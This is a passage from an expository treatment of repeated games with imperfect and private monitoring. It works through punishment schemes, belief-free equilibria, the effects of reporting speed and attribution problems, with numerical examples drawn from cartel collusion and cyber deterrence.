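V = (1 − δ) + δ(V − 0.05L), which gives V = 1 − 0.05/0.45 = 1 − 1/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.89.

The alarm is 10 times as likely after a defection (50%) as after cooperation (5%). Calculating in today's payoffs gives the same result. Defection raises the chance of an alarm by 0.45, so a punishment must lower an agent's payoff by 1/0.45, or about 2.2, to cancel a gain of 1. False alarms trigger that punishment in 5% of cooperative periods, for an expected loss of 0.11 per period.

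Once δ reaches 0.71, greater patience lets the agents use a smaller L but doesn't reduce the expected loss of 0.11. No other scheme in which both agents always do the same thing can yield more than 0.89, because this one already gives them the best available future whenever no alarm sounds.

In a simple version with δ = 0.9, the agents defect for four periods after each alarm and then resume cooperating, which gives each agent about 0.87. Three periods would not quite deter defection. To get the full 0.89, the agents can hold a public lottery after each alarm, with a 28% chance that they defect permanently and a 72% chance that they keep cooperating.

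This ceiling exists because even the worst signal is only ten times more likely after a defection. Some signals have no such limit. If a price moves with normally distributed noise, an extremely low price can be almost conclusive evidence of defection, and very patient firms can wait for one before they punish. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that in their model, collusion approaches full efficiency as the interest rate goes to zero, if the length of a period is held fixed.

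### Solving the game one period at a time

The calculation of L used a general technique. A strategy must specify an action after every possible sequence of signals, so a direct search through strategies is hopeless. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, search through payoffs instead. They summarise the whole future after each signal by a promise, which is the average payoff that each agent can expect from the next period on. The method has four steps:

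1. Choose a set W of payoffs that the agents may promise one another.
2. Pick an action for each agent today, and attach a promise from W to each signal.
3. Check that no agent would gain by choosing another action today, counting both its immediate payoff and the effect on its expected promise.
4. If the check succeeds, record each agent's average payoff, which is (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times the expected promise.

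If every payoff in W is among the recorded payoffs, W is *self-generating*, and every payoff in it is an equilibrium payoff. The agents can keep any promise from W by choosing suitable actions in the next period and promising further payoffs from W, and they can repeat this indefinitely.

To find all the equilibrium payoffs, one starts with a set large enough to contain them and repeats the steps, each time discarding the payoffs that cannot be supported. If A and B always act alike, their average payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, cooperation today requires the promised payoff after an alarm to be 0.247 lower than after silence. If the best available promise is x, the best payoff they can support is 0.1 × 0.889 + 0.9x. Starting from x = 1, the upper bound falls to 0.989, then to 0.979, and converges to 0.889.

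At δ = 0.7, the required gap between the two promises is 0.952. The ceiling on promises falls from 1 to 0.967 and then to 0.943, which is smaller than the gap, so the agents can no longer support cooperation. They can then support only defection, and the ceiling falls to 0.

Abreu and colleagues also proved that the agents need only promise payoffs at the extremes of the equilibrium set, which the paper calls the "bang-bang" property. The lottery at the end of the last calculation is an example, since it leads to either the best or the worst symmetric equilibrium. Abreu and colleagues further proved that the equilibrium set never shrinks as δ rises. Patient agents did badly under permanent punishment only because they kept using a harsher punishment than they needed.

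In an earlier study of cartels, the same three economists found that the best symmetric scheme has only two regimes, collusion and a price war. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, firms produce far more during the price war than they would in a one-shot equilibrium, because very low prices make an early return to collusion more likely.

### Compensating the victim

A price war leaves both sides worse off. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) that patient agents can avoid nearly all of this loss if the signals distinguish one agent's deviations from another's, because they can then punish the suspect in a way that makes the other agent better off.

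Suppose that A and B have two alarms in place of one. Together they sound as often as the single alarm did.

| | Alarm A | Alarm B | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| **A defects** | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| **B defects** | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.5 |

Suppose also that the agents can pay each other. When alarm A sounds, A pays B 2.5 in the next period, and when alarm B sounds, B pays A. At δ = 0.9, a defection by A raises its expected payment by 0.9 × 0.45 × 2.5, or 1.01, slightly more than the 1 it gains by defecting. False alarms are as common as before, but on average each agent receives as much from them as it pays. Both therefore average 1, compared with 0.89 under the best scheme with a single alarm. The agents can enforce the payments by defecting forever if either refuses to pay. Refusing would save 2.5 but forfeit future cooperation worth 9.

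A single alarm cannot support such payments, because it sounds equally often whether A or B has defected. Both are deterred only if each loses at least 2.2 when it sounds. Any payment from A to B would strengthen A's incentive to cooperate and weaken B's by the same amount. The ceiling of 0.89 on their average payoff therefore also applies to schemes that treat A and B differently, at least if the agents don't randomise and their strategies depend only on the alarm.

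The general condition, *pairwise full rank*, extends individual full rank to two agents at once. For a given pair of actions, there is one row of signal probabilities for each action A alone could switch to, one for each action B alone could switch to, and one for the case in which neither switches. The rows must again be linearly independent. If each agent has two actions, there are three rows, so there must be at least three possible signals. The table above meets the condition, but the single alarm does not, because it has only two outcomes and the rows for the two defections are identical. Pairwise full rank at one pair of actions is enough to sustain payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium. The full folk theorem also requires individual full rank at every pure action pair.

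Without money, the agents have to transfer value through future play. If alarm A sounds, A could cooperate for a while as B defects, but each such period lowers A's payoff by 2 and raises B's by only 1, so half of A's loss is wasted. The agents can avoid this waste by aiming slightly below full cooperation. If each averages 0.9, for example, A's payoff can fall by as much as 0.3 while B's rises by the same amount. At δ = 0.99, the agents need to shift only about 0.02 after one alarm, and they may shift it back after later alarms.

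A long run of alarms against the same agent would use up the room for lossless transfers. The proof therefore works within a set of payoffs whose smooth, curved boundary is almost straight over short distances, so small transfers along it waste very little. As δ rises, the necessary transfers shrink and the agents can aim closer to full cooperation. The remaining loss shrinks only at the square-root rate described earlier. *Rate of Convergence in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) proves that strategies based on private information cannot speed this up appreciably if every signal is possible after every action.

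Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe how this problem arose in the cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed. Its members first tried to hold a target price. When prices fell, the European firms blamed the American company ADM, which was indeed overproducing, but the members could not tell from the price alone who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each firm's output figures every month, and a firm that sold more than its allotment had to buy lysine from the firms that had sold less. This let the members identify the deviator and compensate the others without a price war.

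### Why faster reactions can hurt

Under perfect monitoring, agents that react faster find cooperation easier, because a deviator has less time to profit. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that noisy monitoring can reverse this. The paper distinguishes three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and quicker release of accumulated evidence. With noisy monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps, but shorter periods and quicker release can make cooperation harder, because the agents then act on less evidence at a time.

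Slower reporting can help in the single-alarm example. Suppose that A and B learn only after every second period whether the alarm sounded in each of the last two, and that they punish only if it sounded in both. Two false alarms in a row happen with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If an agent defects in one of the two periods, the probability rises to 2.5%. The punishment must now reduce an agent's payoff by about 44, measured in today's payoffs, because the increase in probability, 0.0225, times 44 is about 1. Innocent agents each lose an expected 0.0025 × 44, or 0.11, the same as before. But they now lose this amount only once every two periods, so each agent's average payoff rises from 0.89 to about 0.94.

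Only patient agents can use this scheme. Even permanent defection reduces the present value of an agent's payoffs by 44 only if δ is about 0.98 or more. Batches of three periods would raise the average to about 0.96, but they require a δ of about 0.999. The first result must also stay hidden, like the running score in Radner's reviews, because an agent that knew it had already passed could safely defect.

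#### When the signal is a continuous, noisy price

Shorter periods can do more damage than quick reports. Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied two firms that choose how much of an identical product to make and watch a price that moves continuously with random demand. They proved that the firms' profits fall to the competitive level as the time between decisions shrinks towards zero. In their numerical example, full collusion would raise profits by 12.5%, but firms that can change output 100 times a year gain at most 1.5%. The result holds even in a version of the model where anyone looking at the price can tell whether the firms are colluding.

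The reason is that false alarms multiply. Suppose that A and B watch the same continuous, noisy reading. Cooperating is worth 1 a day to each, defecting gains an extra 1 a day, and the harshest punishment wipes out the value of 100 days of cooperation. Suppose also that they act once a day and that a defection lowers the day's average reading by one standard deviation. To deter defection, the agents must make punishment one percentage point more likely after it. They can do this by punishing only when the day's average is at least 3.3 standard deviations below normal, which happens by chance on about 0.05% of days. The expected loss is 0.05 a day.

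If the agents act 100 times a day, one defection gains only 0.01, so deterring it requires the defection to raise the chance of punishment by just 0.01 percentage points. But the reading over a hundredth of a day is much noisier, and a defection lowers it by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The best cut-off now produces a false alarm in about 0.022% of periods, or about a 2.2% chance each day. Each false alarm loses 100 days of cooperation, so the expected loss per day is 2.2 days of cooperation, which is more than cooperation is worth.

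Payments between the firms do not help, because the price depends only on total output. Suppose the firms take turns, with one producing the whole monopoly output while the other stays idle. To stop the idle firm from selling in secret, they could extend the active firm's turn whenever the price is low, but the active firm would then want to push the price down itself. Sannikov and Skrzypacz found an exception when each firm's capacity equals the monopoly output. An active firm at full capacity cannot overproduce, so the firms can use payments to discipline the idle one without giving the active one a reason to cheat.

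This is consistent with the general limit on incentives from Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2023 work. Detectability, measured by chi-squared divergence, falls here about as fast as 1 − δ, so that limit still allows cooperation. Cooperation fails because the shared signal doesn't show which agent deviated, so the agents must rely on punishments that hurt both.

#### When the signal is a sudden event

The effect of speed is different if evidence arrives as separate events. Suppose the alarm can go off at any moment, with a 5% chance of at least one alarm in a day of cooperation and a 50% chance in a day of defection. If the agents act 100 times a day, an alarm is less likely in each period, but it is still at least ten times as likely after a defection as after cooperation, so the loss from false alarms does not grow.

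Good news works less well as a signal. Suppose that a favourable event, such as a completed order, occurs at least once on 95% of days when both agents cooperate and on 50% of days when one defects. The agents can punish after a day without such an event, which is exactly as informative as the original alarm. In a hundredth of a day, however, no event occurs 97% of the time under cooperation and 99% of the time after a defection, so the absence of an event provides almost no evidence of defection.

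| What the agents observe | Loss, acting once a day | Loss, acting 10 times a day | Loss, acting 100 times a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A continuous, noisy reading | 0.05 | 0.52 | 2.2 |
| Sudden bad news | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sudden good news | 0.11 | 3.9 | 43 |

The figures are each agent's expected daily loss from false alarms when cooperation is worth 1 a day and the agents judge each period by that period's signal. If the loss is above 1, joint punishment cannot sustain cooperation.

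Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, generalized this contrast for two agents. When the agents act very often, they can use sudden events both to transfer value and to trigger punishments that hurt both, but they can use continuous information only for transfers. A cartel of chemical firms, for example, might follow the futures price of its product almost continuously, while a large client's purchase is a rare event that reveals much more. The result assumes that actions change the average of the continuous signal but not its volatility. If cheating makes a price more volatile, false alarms do much less damage.

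### Agents that act in milliseconds

For software that acts every millisecond, δ is almost exactly 1 from one action to the next, so impatience hardly limits cooperation. But each millisecond also brings very little evidence of whether anyone has deviated. If such agents share one continuous, noisy signal that doesn't show who deviated, and they reconsider their punishments at every step, the theory predicts they will sustain little or no cooperation.

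Agents would not solve the problem by resolving to look only at daily averages. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why with a two-period version. A firm that sees a high price in the first period has room to overproduce in the second. It also expects its rival to cut output after a low price to avert a war, so it overproduces in the first period too. The agents must be unable to avoid the delay, for instance because their systems cannot change output more often or because someone else holds back the data. A service that publishes each firm's sales once a month could therefore help a cartel more than a live feed of the market price.

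Some evidence comes from people, on a much slower timescale. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo ran a laboratory version of the quantity game with noisy prices and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. The theory predicts that some flexibility helps collusion and too much hinders it. They found that under imperfect monitoring, the ability to react quickly no longer made collusion easier.

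It is also unclear whether a price is still a continuous signal at the scale of milliseconds. Fudenberg and Levine point out in *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals* that prices and sales are discrete, so players who looked often enough would see at most one transaction per period. They show that different ways of making play more frequent can lead to the same signal process in the limit but very different equilibria. Two trading programs that see individual orders may be closer to the case of sudden events. Whether speed undermines their cooperation would then depend on what a single order reveals and whether cheating makes such orders more or less common.

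## Can a threat hold when each agent sees something different?

When A and B shared an alarm, each could start punishing knowing that the other had heard it too. Rivals often have no shared signal, for example when each firm sees only its own sales. Misperception creates the same problem, because B cannot know that A has misread B's move. Sekiguchi (2000) concluded in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* that every economic model involves at least a little private monitoring.

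Suppose A and B keep their payoffs and a δ of 0.9. After each period, each agent gets a private reading of the other's move. Each reading is wrong 5% of the time, and the two agents' errors are independent. Neither agent learns anything more from its own payoffs.

### Why trigger strategies unravel

Suppose both agents follow grim trigger, which now means cooperating until the first bad reading and then defecting forever. In the first period, A cooperates and gets a bad reading. A knows that B's strategy was to cooperate, so the reading must be an error. There is a 95% chance that B read A's move correctly and will keep cooperating.

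If A now punishes, as its strategy prescribes, it can expect a total of about 2.0 in today's payoffs, because B will soon notice and defect as well. If A ignores the bad reading, it can expect about 5.2. Punishing would be the better choice only if the chance that B was still cooperating were below about 23%.

So A ignores the bad reading. B can work this out in advance, so it knows that its first defection will gain 1 and provoke no retaliation. The same holds for A, so both defect in the first period and the arrangement collapses. Better monitoring doesn't help, because if readings were wrong only once in a thousand periods, A would be even surer that B had not yet seen a bad reading. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) note in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* that grim trigger has no counterpart under private monitoring, however precise.

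The agents lack common knowledge of when punishment has begun. After a public alarm, each knows that it has begun, knows that the other knows, and so on. With private readings, A may start punishing after a misreading, and B then sees what looks like an unprovoked defection. The penal code described earlier also fails, because A cannot distinguish B's punishment from a fresh deviation.

Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version of this in 1991. As Jehiel and Samuelson explain, the theorem assumes that readings are independent, that agents do not randomise, and that an agent acts the same way whenever it has the same beliefs about what the other has seen. The agents then play a one-shot equilibrium in every period, so A and B always defect. Most later attempts to sustain cooperation drop at least one of these assumptions.

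### Random initial play

A learns nothing from its first bad reading because it is certain that B cooperated. In 1997 Sekiguchi showed that the agents can remove this certainty by randomising at the start. Each privately chooses between grim trigger and permanent defection, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the same two strategies. A bad reading may then mean that B has been defecting from the start.

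The scheme works most easily for agents that are not very patient, so suppose for now that δ is 0.6. Each agent then starts with grim trigger 85% of the time. A is willing to cooperate if it thinks the chance that B is still cooperating is at least 85%. A good first reading raises this chance to 94%, and a bad one lowers it to 22%. A therefore has a strict incentive to follow the strategy in either case.

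The threat also holds when a bad reading follows a long run of good ones, but for a different reason. By then A is nearly sure that B started with grim trigger. The two simple explanations for the bad reading are that A has just misread B's cooperation, or that B misread A one period earlier and is now punishing. Each requires exactly one error, so they are about equally likely. A's estimate of the probability that B is still cooperating falls to 46%, so A punishes.

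With δ at 0.9, the same reading would not be enough, because an agent that values future cooperation so highly keeps cooperating unless the chance is below 23%. More patience makes this kind of punishment harder to trigger. The agents can lower the effective δ to 0.6 with a public lottery that has a one-in-three chance, every period, of erasing the history and restarting the game. They could instead split play into five interleaved games, each played every fifth period with its own history, which reduces δ to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

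With the lottery, each agent averages 0.70. Restarting slightly more often raises this to about 0.84, roughly the most the scheme allows at this error rate. As errors become rarer, the average can approach 1. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) proved this for every two-player prisoner's dilemma and extended the method to more players. In that version, an agent's plan depends only on its current belief about the other's plan, so the agent doesn't need to remember the readings.

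### Signals that are almost public

The agents don't need to randomise if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each still misreads 5% of the time, but that nine in ten errors affect both agents in the same period. If A cooperates in the first period and gets a bad reading, there is a 90% chance that B got one too and is about to punish, which leaves a 10% chance that B is still cooperating. With these errors, A prefers to defect whenever the chance that B is still cooperating is below about 18%, so grim trigger holds even at δ = 0.9. Bhaskar and Obara showed that this cannot happen if the errors are independent.

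Even so, an equilibrium that works under public monitoring may not survive a small amount of privacy. Mailath and Morris (1999), in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, described a simple equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with public signals that fails in private-monitoring games arbitrarily close to it. They also found that an equilibrium survives if its strategies have bounded recall, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends only on the last few signals. If A and B once saw different things, the discrepancy drops out of memory after a fixed number of periods and they are very likely to agree again on what to do, whereas under grim trigger a single old discrepancy can affect their behaviour for ever.

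Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, went further and showed that for broad classes of almost-public signals, bounded recall is essentially the only behaviour that keeps agents coordinated. Agents that see nearly the same thing should therefore forgive after a fixed time, if only to stay coordinated.

### Exchanging reports

Agents that can talk can make their private signals public only if they report them truthfully, but nobody else saw agent A's signal and no evidence could expose a false report. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, identifies this as the main obstacle. If A's report of a bad signal sets off a price war, A loses by reporting it and will keep quiet, but if the report makes agent B compensate A, A gains by inventing bad signals.

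In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, removed both temptations by making each agent's future payoff independent of its own report. An agent then gains nothing by lying, so it may as well report honestly.

With a third agent, C, the scheme can avoid waste. If C reports a bad reading of A, A pays B, and if C reports a bad reading of B, B pays A. False alarms only move money between A and B, as with the two separate alarms discussed earlier, and C's payoff does not change. Kandori and Matsushima therefore required that, for any pair of agents, the readings of all the others show whether one of the pair deviated and which one.

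With only A and B, a fine that B pays because of A's report has to be destroyed, because it cannot go to A and there is nobody else to receive it. A defection makes a bad reading 90 percentage points more likely, so the fine must be at least 1/0.9, or 1.11, to cancel the gain of 1. An honest agent pays it 5% of the time and loses 0.056 per period, leaving an average of 0.944. The agents can reduce this loss by withholding their reports and releasing them in batches, for the same reason that slower reporting helped with a shared alarm.

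Some collusion may depend on firms being able to exchange unverifiable messages. According to Heller's *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (2017), Awaya and Krishna showed in 2016 that, under some plausible forms of private monitoring, firms that can exchange such messages reach a higher level of collusion than they could without them.

An agent that is indifferent between honesty and lying might lie for a trivial reason. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, therefore studied equilibria in which any deviation in action or message that affects what happens later leaves the deviator worse off by at least some fixed amount. This is possible only if an agent's report affects its own future, so the agents have to judge reports against one another. McLean and colleagues found conditions on the joint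 distribution of all the messages under which a folk theorem still holds.

### Punishing without knowing what the other saw

Agents that cannot talk can also use strategies that don't require them to guess what the other has seen. Piccione, and separately Ely and Välimäki (1999), discovered such strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) later defined them generally. A pair of strategies is *belief-free* if, at every point in the game, each agent's plan is a best reply to the other's, whatever either has seen. So an agent that secretly learned the other's whole history would have no reason to change its plan.

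In the example game, each agent cooperates or defects according to its mode, and both start in cooperating mode. After a bad reading, an agent in cooperating mode switches to defecting mode with probability s. After a good reading, an agent in defecting mode switches back with the same probability. Otherwise, it stays in its current mode.

Write ε for the error rate, R for A's average payoff when B is in cooperating mode (A is being rewarded), P for A's average payoff when B is in defecting mode, and G for the difference R − P. If B is cooperating, then

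- if A cooperates, R = (1 − δ) × 1 + δ(R − εsG);
- if A defects, R = (1 − δ) × 2 + δ(R − (1 − ε)sG).

B wants A to be indifferent, so both equations must hold. Subtracting one from the other gives

δ(1 − 2ε)sG = 1 − δ.

If B is defecting, then

- if A cooperates, P = (1 − δ) × (−1) + δ(P + (1 − ε)sG);
- if A defects, P = (1 − δ) × 0 + δ(P + εsG).

These give the same condition, because defecting gains A exactly 1 whatever B does. This is why one value of s serves in both directions. Putting the condition back into the equations gives

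R = 1 − ε/(1 − 2ε), P = ε/(1 − 2ε) and s = (1 − δ)/(δ(1 − 4ε)).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, R is 0.944, P is 0.056 and s is 0.139. B answers an apparent defection by defecting about one time in seven, and forgives at the same rate after apparent cooperation. In today's payoffs, having B in cooperating mode next period is worth 8 to A. By cooperating now, A raises the chance of a good reading by 90 percentage points, which raises the chance of that mode by 12.5 points. The expected gain is 0.125 × 8 = 1, which equals the payoff A gives up by cooperating.

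A is therefore indifferent in every period, whatever mode B is in and whatever A believes about that mode. A is willing to follow the same two-mode rule, which keeps B indifferent too.

The scheme works only if G is positive, which requires an error rate below 1/4. It also requires δ ≥ 1/(2 − 4ε), because s is a probability and cannot exceed 1. This minimum δ is about 0.56 with 5% errors. With no errors it is 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger under perfect monitoring, and it approaches 1 as the error rate approaches 1/4.

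Under this rule, the chance that an agent is cooperating falls from 100% at the start to about 75% after 50 periods and 62% after 100, and it eventually approaches 50%. The average is as high as 0.944 because an agent with a δ of 0.9 gives little weight to periods that far ahead. More patient agents would use a smaller s, which slows the decline proportionally.

Ely and colleagues proved that two modes per agent are enough to achieve any payoff that belief-free strategies can support. These strategies yield a folk theorem in the prisoner's dilemma with accurate monitoring, but not in most other games, even as the noise vanishes.

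### Can patient agents always cooperate?

When single readings are too noisy, an agent can pool them, as Radner's employer did. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, used this idea to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma that doesn't require the agents' readings to have any particular accuracy, provided the readings are independent given the agents' actions. Each agent repeats one action throughout a long review phase, and the other agent decides at the end whether to reward or punish it.

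Sugaya's 2012 paper explains that if B's signals are correlated with A's, B can use them to guess at the running score A is keeping, and can cheat once B has probably passed, as in Radner's reviews. With independent signals, B learns nothing about A's score.

To handle correlated signals, Sugaya first let the agents talk. Between review rounds, each announces what it will do next. If A announces something other than what B's history calls for, B adjusts its strategy so that A's best reply is to do what it announced, and B also punishes A for the wrong announcement. Sugaya then replaced the talk with messages sent through the agents' moves.

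*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) gives a folk theorem for two agents. For all but exceptional signal structures, sufficiently patient agents can sustain the outcomes the theorem covers without talking to each other or using a public lottery. The main assumption is that each agent has enough possible signals. An earlier working paper with the same title (Sugaya, 2011) gives a version for any number of agents.

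In principle, then, private monitoring alone does not prevent very patient agents from cooperating. But the theorem shows only that such equilibria exist, and it is hard to imagine two firms finding, without help, a strategy that alternates long reviews with messages coded in prices.

### Why would an indifferent agent punish?

Belief-free punishment fits poorly with the idea of a credible threat. B is willing to punish A after a bad reading only because B gets the same payoff whether or not it punishes. B would do just as well if it never punished, and then A would have no reason to cooperate.

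Heller examined what happens if a few members of a large population try another strategy. Suppose some agents that always defect join a population that uses the two-mode rule. A permanent defector averages 0.944 against a two-mode agent, exactly what two-mode agents average with one another. Against a permanent defector, another permanent defector gets 0, while a two-mode agent gets about −0.47. Permanent defectors therefore average more than two-mode agents as soon as any are present, and they take over.

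Heller proved that this is a general problem. In the prisoner's dilemma and many public-goods games, the only belief-free equilibria that pass even a mild test of stability are those that repeat an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The equilibria that Bhaskar and Obara constructed also fail the test. Equilibria in which agents exchange reports pass, because the agents have strict incentives about what to do and are indifferent only about what to report. Heller leaves open whether any strategy without communication could sustain stable cooperation when agents' readings are independent. If none can, evidence of communication would be central to proving collusion in such markets. The argument is strongest for agents that find their strategies by trial and error or by copying whatever has done well.

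The formula for s implies that agents should retaliate less often when their monitoring is more accurate, about 19% of the time with 10% errors and about 12% with 1% errors. Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama (2013) in which people instead retaliated more severely when their monitoring was more accurate.

A standard defence of random strategies is John Harsanyi's 1973 result that they need not involve real indifference. If each agent's payoffs vary slightly for reasons that only it can see, it has a definite preference every time, but its choices look random to others. In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) tested this defence on the strategies that Ely and Välimäki use, in a setting where agents see each other's moves. They found that it works if agents have unlimited memory but fails if they remember only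 the previous period. Roughly, it fails because a small private shock that determines B's choice tends to determine it the same way whether A cooperated or defected last time, so B stops responding to A. According to Bhaskar and Obara, the defence works better for strategies that randomise only at the start, because private shocks can determine that one choice and agents have a strict incentive for every later one.

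The two-mode rule also depends on knowing δ exactly. Suppose B uses s = 0.139, the right value for δ = 0.9, but A's δ is really 0.91. Each time A cooperates, it gives up 1 for a future gain of 1.05, so it strictly prefers to cooperate all the time and will never punish B. If A's δ is 0.89, the future gain is only 0.95, so A never cooperates.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, tested for this sensitivity by checking whether the same strategies remain optimal for every sufficiently high δ. They call an equilibrium that passes a *Blackwell equilibrium*. Grim trigger passes under perfect monitoring, since it works for any δ of at least 1/2, and Cavounidis and colleagues proved a slightly weakened folk theorem for that case. With private, independent readings, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, only repetition of the one-shot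 equilibrium passes, because the agents can sustain cooperation only by making one another indifferent, and no single strategy does that at two different values of δ.

This is a demanding test, and two firms that face the same interest rate may know each other's δ fairly well. But a difference of 0.01 is enough to break the example, so the two-mode rule is a poor guide to what real agents would do. Together, the objections suggest that silent cooperation is fragile when errors are independent. It is more secure when agents see nearly the same thing or can exchange reports.

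### Learning from records of past play

Jehiel and Samuelson instead dropped the assumption that agents understand exactly how the others behave. In their model, A forms its expectations of B from a record of how earlier pairs played the game. The record lists what those players did but not what they saw, since their signals were private. It also mixes long relationships with short ones in which everybody defects, and A cannot tell which is which.

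A cannot estimate B's behaviour after every possible history because there are far too many. A therefore sorts them into a few classes, such as histories with no defection and histories with at least one, and calculates how often players cooperated after each class. In a small illustrative record from Jehiel and Samuelson, players cooperated in 5 of 8 cases after a history with no defection and in 1 of 4 after a history with at least one.

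A then expects B to follow these averages. If A defects, the history is no longer clean, and A predicts that B's chance of cooperating will fall from 5/8 to 1/4. In the example game, B's cooperation is worth 2 to A, so A expects to lose 0.75 in the next period by defecting, and more in later periods. As long as neither has defected, A also continues to think that B is probably cooperating. Grim trigger needs both beliefs, and a fully rational agent with private readings cannot hold them together.

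A's model of B is wrong because it assumes B responds to A's actual move, which B cannot see, but nothing in the record contradicts it. Over time A revises its estimate of whether B has already defected, and A defects once this seems likely enough. Jehiel and Samuelson found conditions under which such agents cooperate in a steady state, where their own play produces the kind of record from which they formed their expectations. Some of Jehiel and Samuelson's results do not require nearly perfect monitoring.

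The approach relies on agents making a plausible mistake rather than on a delicate equilibrium, so whether it works depends on how they sort the record of past actions. An agent that kept track of what B could have seen would lose the incentive to cooperate. But an agent that learned about its rivals from data on their past actions could easily fail to track this, because the data would not include what those rivals had observed.

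### When a cartel does better with less information

Although private information causes cartels much trouble, Sugaya and Wolitzky have shown that keeping information private can sometimes raise a cartel's profits, particularly when each firm is supposed to keep to its home market.

Sharing information within a cartel can weaken a threat that would otherwise deter its members. Suppose that A and B are members, and that demand in B's home market is high in half of all periods and low in the rest. If A secretly sells there, it gains 3 when demand is high and 1 when it is low. B always notices the intrusion from its own sales, and its retaliation costs A 2.5. If A cannot observe demand in B's market, it expects to gain 2 and stays out. If the cartel circulates sales figures early enough for A to learn that demand is high, A enters because its gain of 3 exceeds the punishment. To keep A out,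 the cartel would then need a punishment above 3, A's largest possible gain, whereas without the figures any punishment above the average gain of 2 is enough.

In this example the shared figures do not help B detect an intruder, because B can see one without them. The lysine cartel's members, by contrast, needed the pooled output figures to identify a cheat. A cartel can also separate the two uses of information by sending its figures to an outside auditor, who reports only whether a firm has broken the agreement.

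## Whom can an agent punish when several could be guilty?

When A and B are the only agents, each knows that the other committed any deviation it did not commit itself. With more agents, a victim may know that someone cheated but not who. Agents can sometimes punish anyway. In Green and Porter's price wars, firms punish one another even though each believes that nobody cheated. But an agent that dislikes hurting the innocent, or is worse off for doing so, needs to work out who was responsible before it retaliates.

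Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender of this kind, with cyberattacks in mind. At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a noisy signal and may retaliate against any of them. An attacker gains some amount x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliation is worth

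βy − (1 − β)(1 − y) = β − (1 − y).

The defender therefore retaliates if β is greater than 1 − y. With y = 0.4, it must be more than 60% sure.

Because y is never negative, the defender has no reason to spare an attacker whose guilt is certain. The model therefore assumes that threats against a known attacker are credible, and its focus is doubt about who attacked. The single value y also covers future consequences, which can include the value of a reputation for retaliating.

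The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. A false alarm points to an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate an attack. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and poor engineering for the damage the Stuxnet worm was doing to its centrifuges. In a misidentification, the evidence points to the wrong party. In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for intrusions that came through Abu Dhabi and sent a strike team there, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

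### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

Suppose that A and B are the only potential attackers and get equally many opportunities. The defender notices every attack and has no false alarms, but its signal names the right attacker only 80% of the time. If A attacks at rate a and B at rate b, a signal that names B is right with probability

0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2a).

| | A signal naming A is right | A signal naming B is right |
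|---|---|---|
| **A and B attack equally often** | 80% | 80% |
| **A attacks four times as often as B** | 94% | 50% |

A defender that needs 60% confidence retaliates against B in the first case and spares it in the second, even though the technical quality of the evidence is the same in both. The signal distinguishes A's attacks from B's well enough to satisfy pairwise full rank, but a defender that cares about guilt must also consider how often each of them attacks.

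B now has a reason to attack more, which makes it more suspect. Suppose B gains 0.5 from any attack, while A gains 2 in 80% of its opportunities and nothing in the rest. A attacks whenever it stands to gain 2, since it loses only 1 if the defender retaliates. In equilibrium B attacks in 30% of its opportunities, which makes a signal naming B 60% reliable and leaves the defender indifferent between retaliating and not. The defender retaliates after 62.5% of these signals, so B's expected loss from attacking (0.8 × 0.625) equals its gain. If A's profitable opportunities become half as common, B's attack rate also halves, to 15%, although B's gains and costs have not changed.

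Baliga and colleagues prove in general that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before. They conclude that a defender cannot deter its adversaries one at a time. If it blamed every attack on the most aggressive one, the rest could attack without being punished. The model has only one equilibrium, and this escalation is limited because suspicion depends on relative attack rates. If A and B both doubled theirs, neither would look more innocent.

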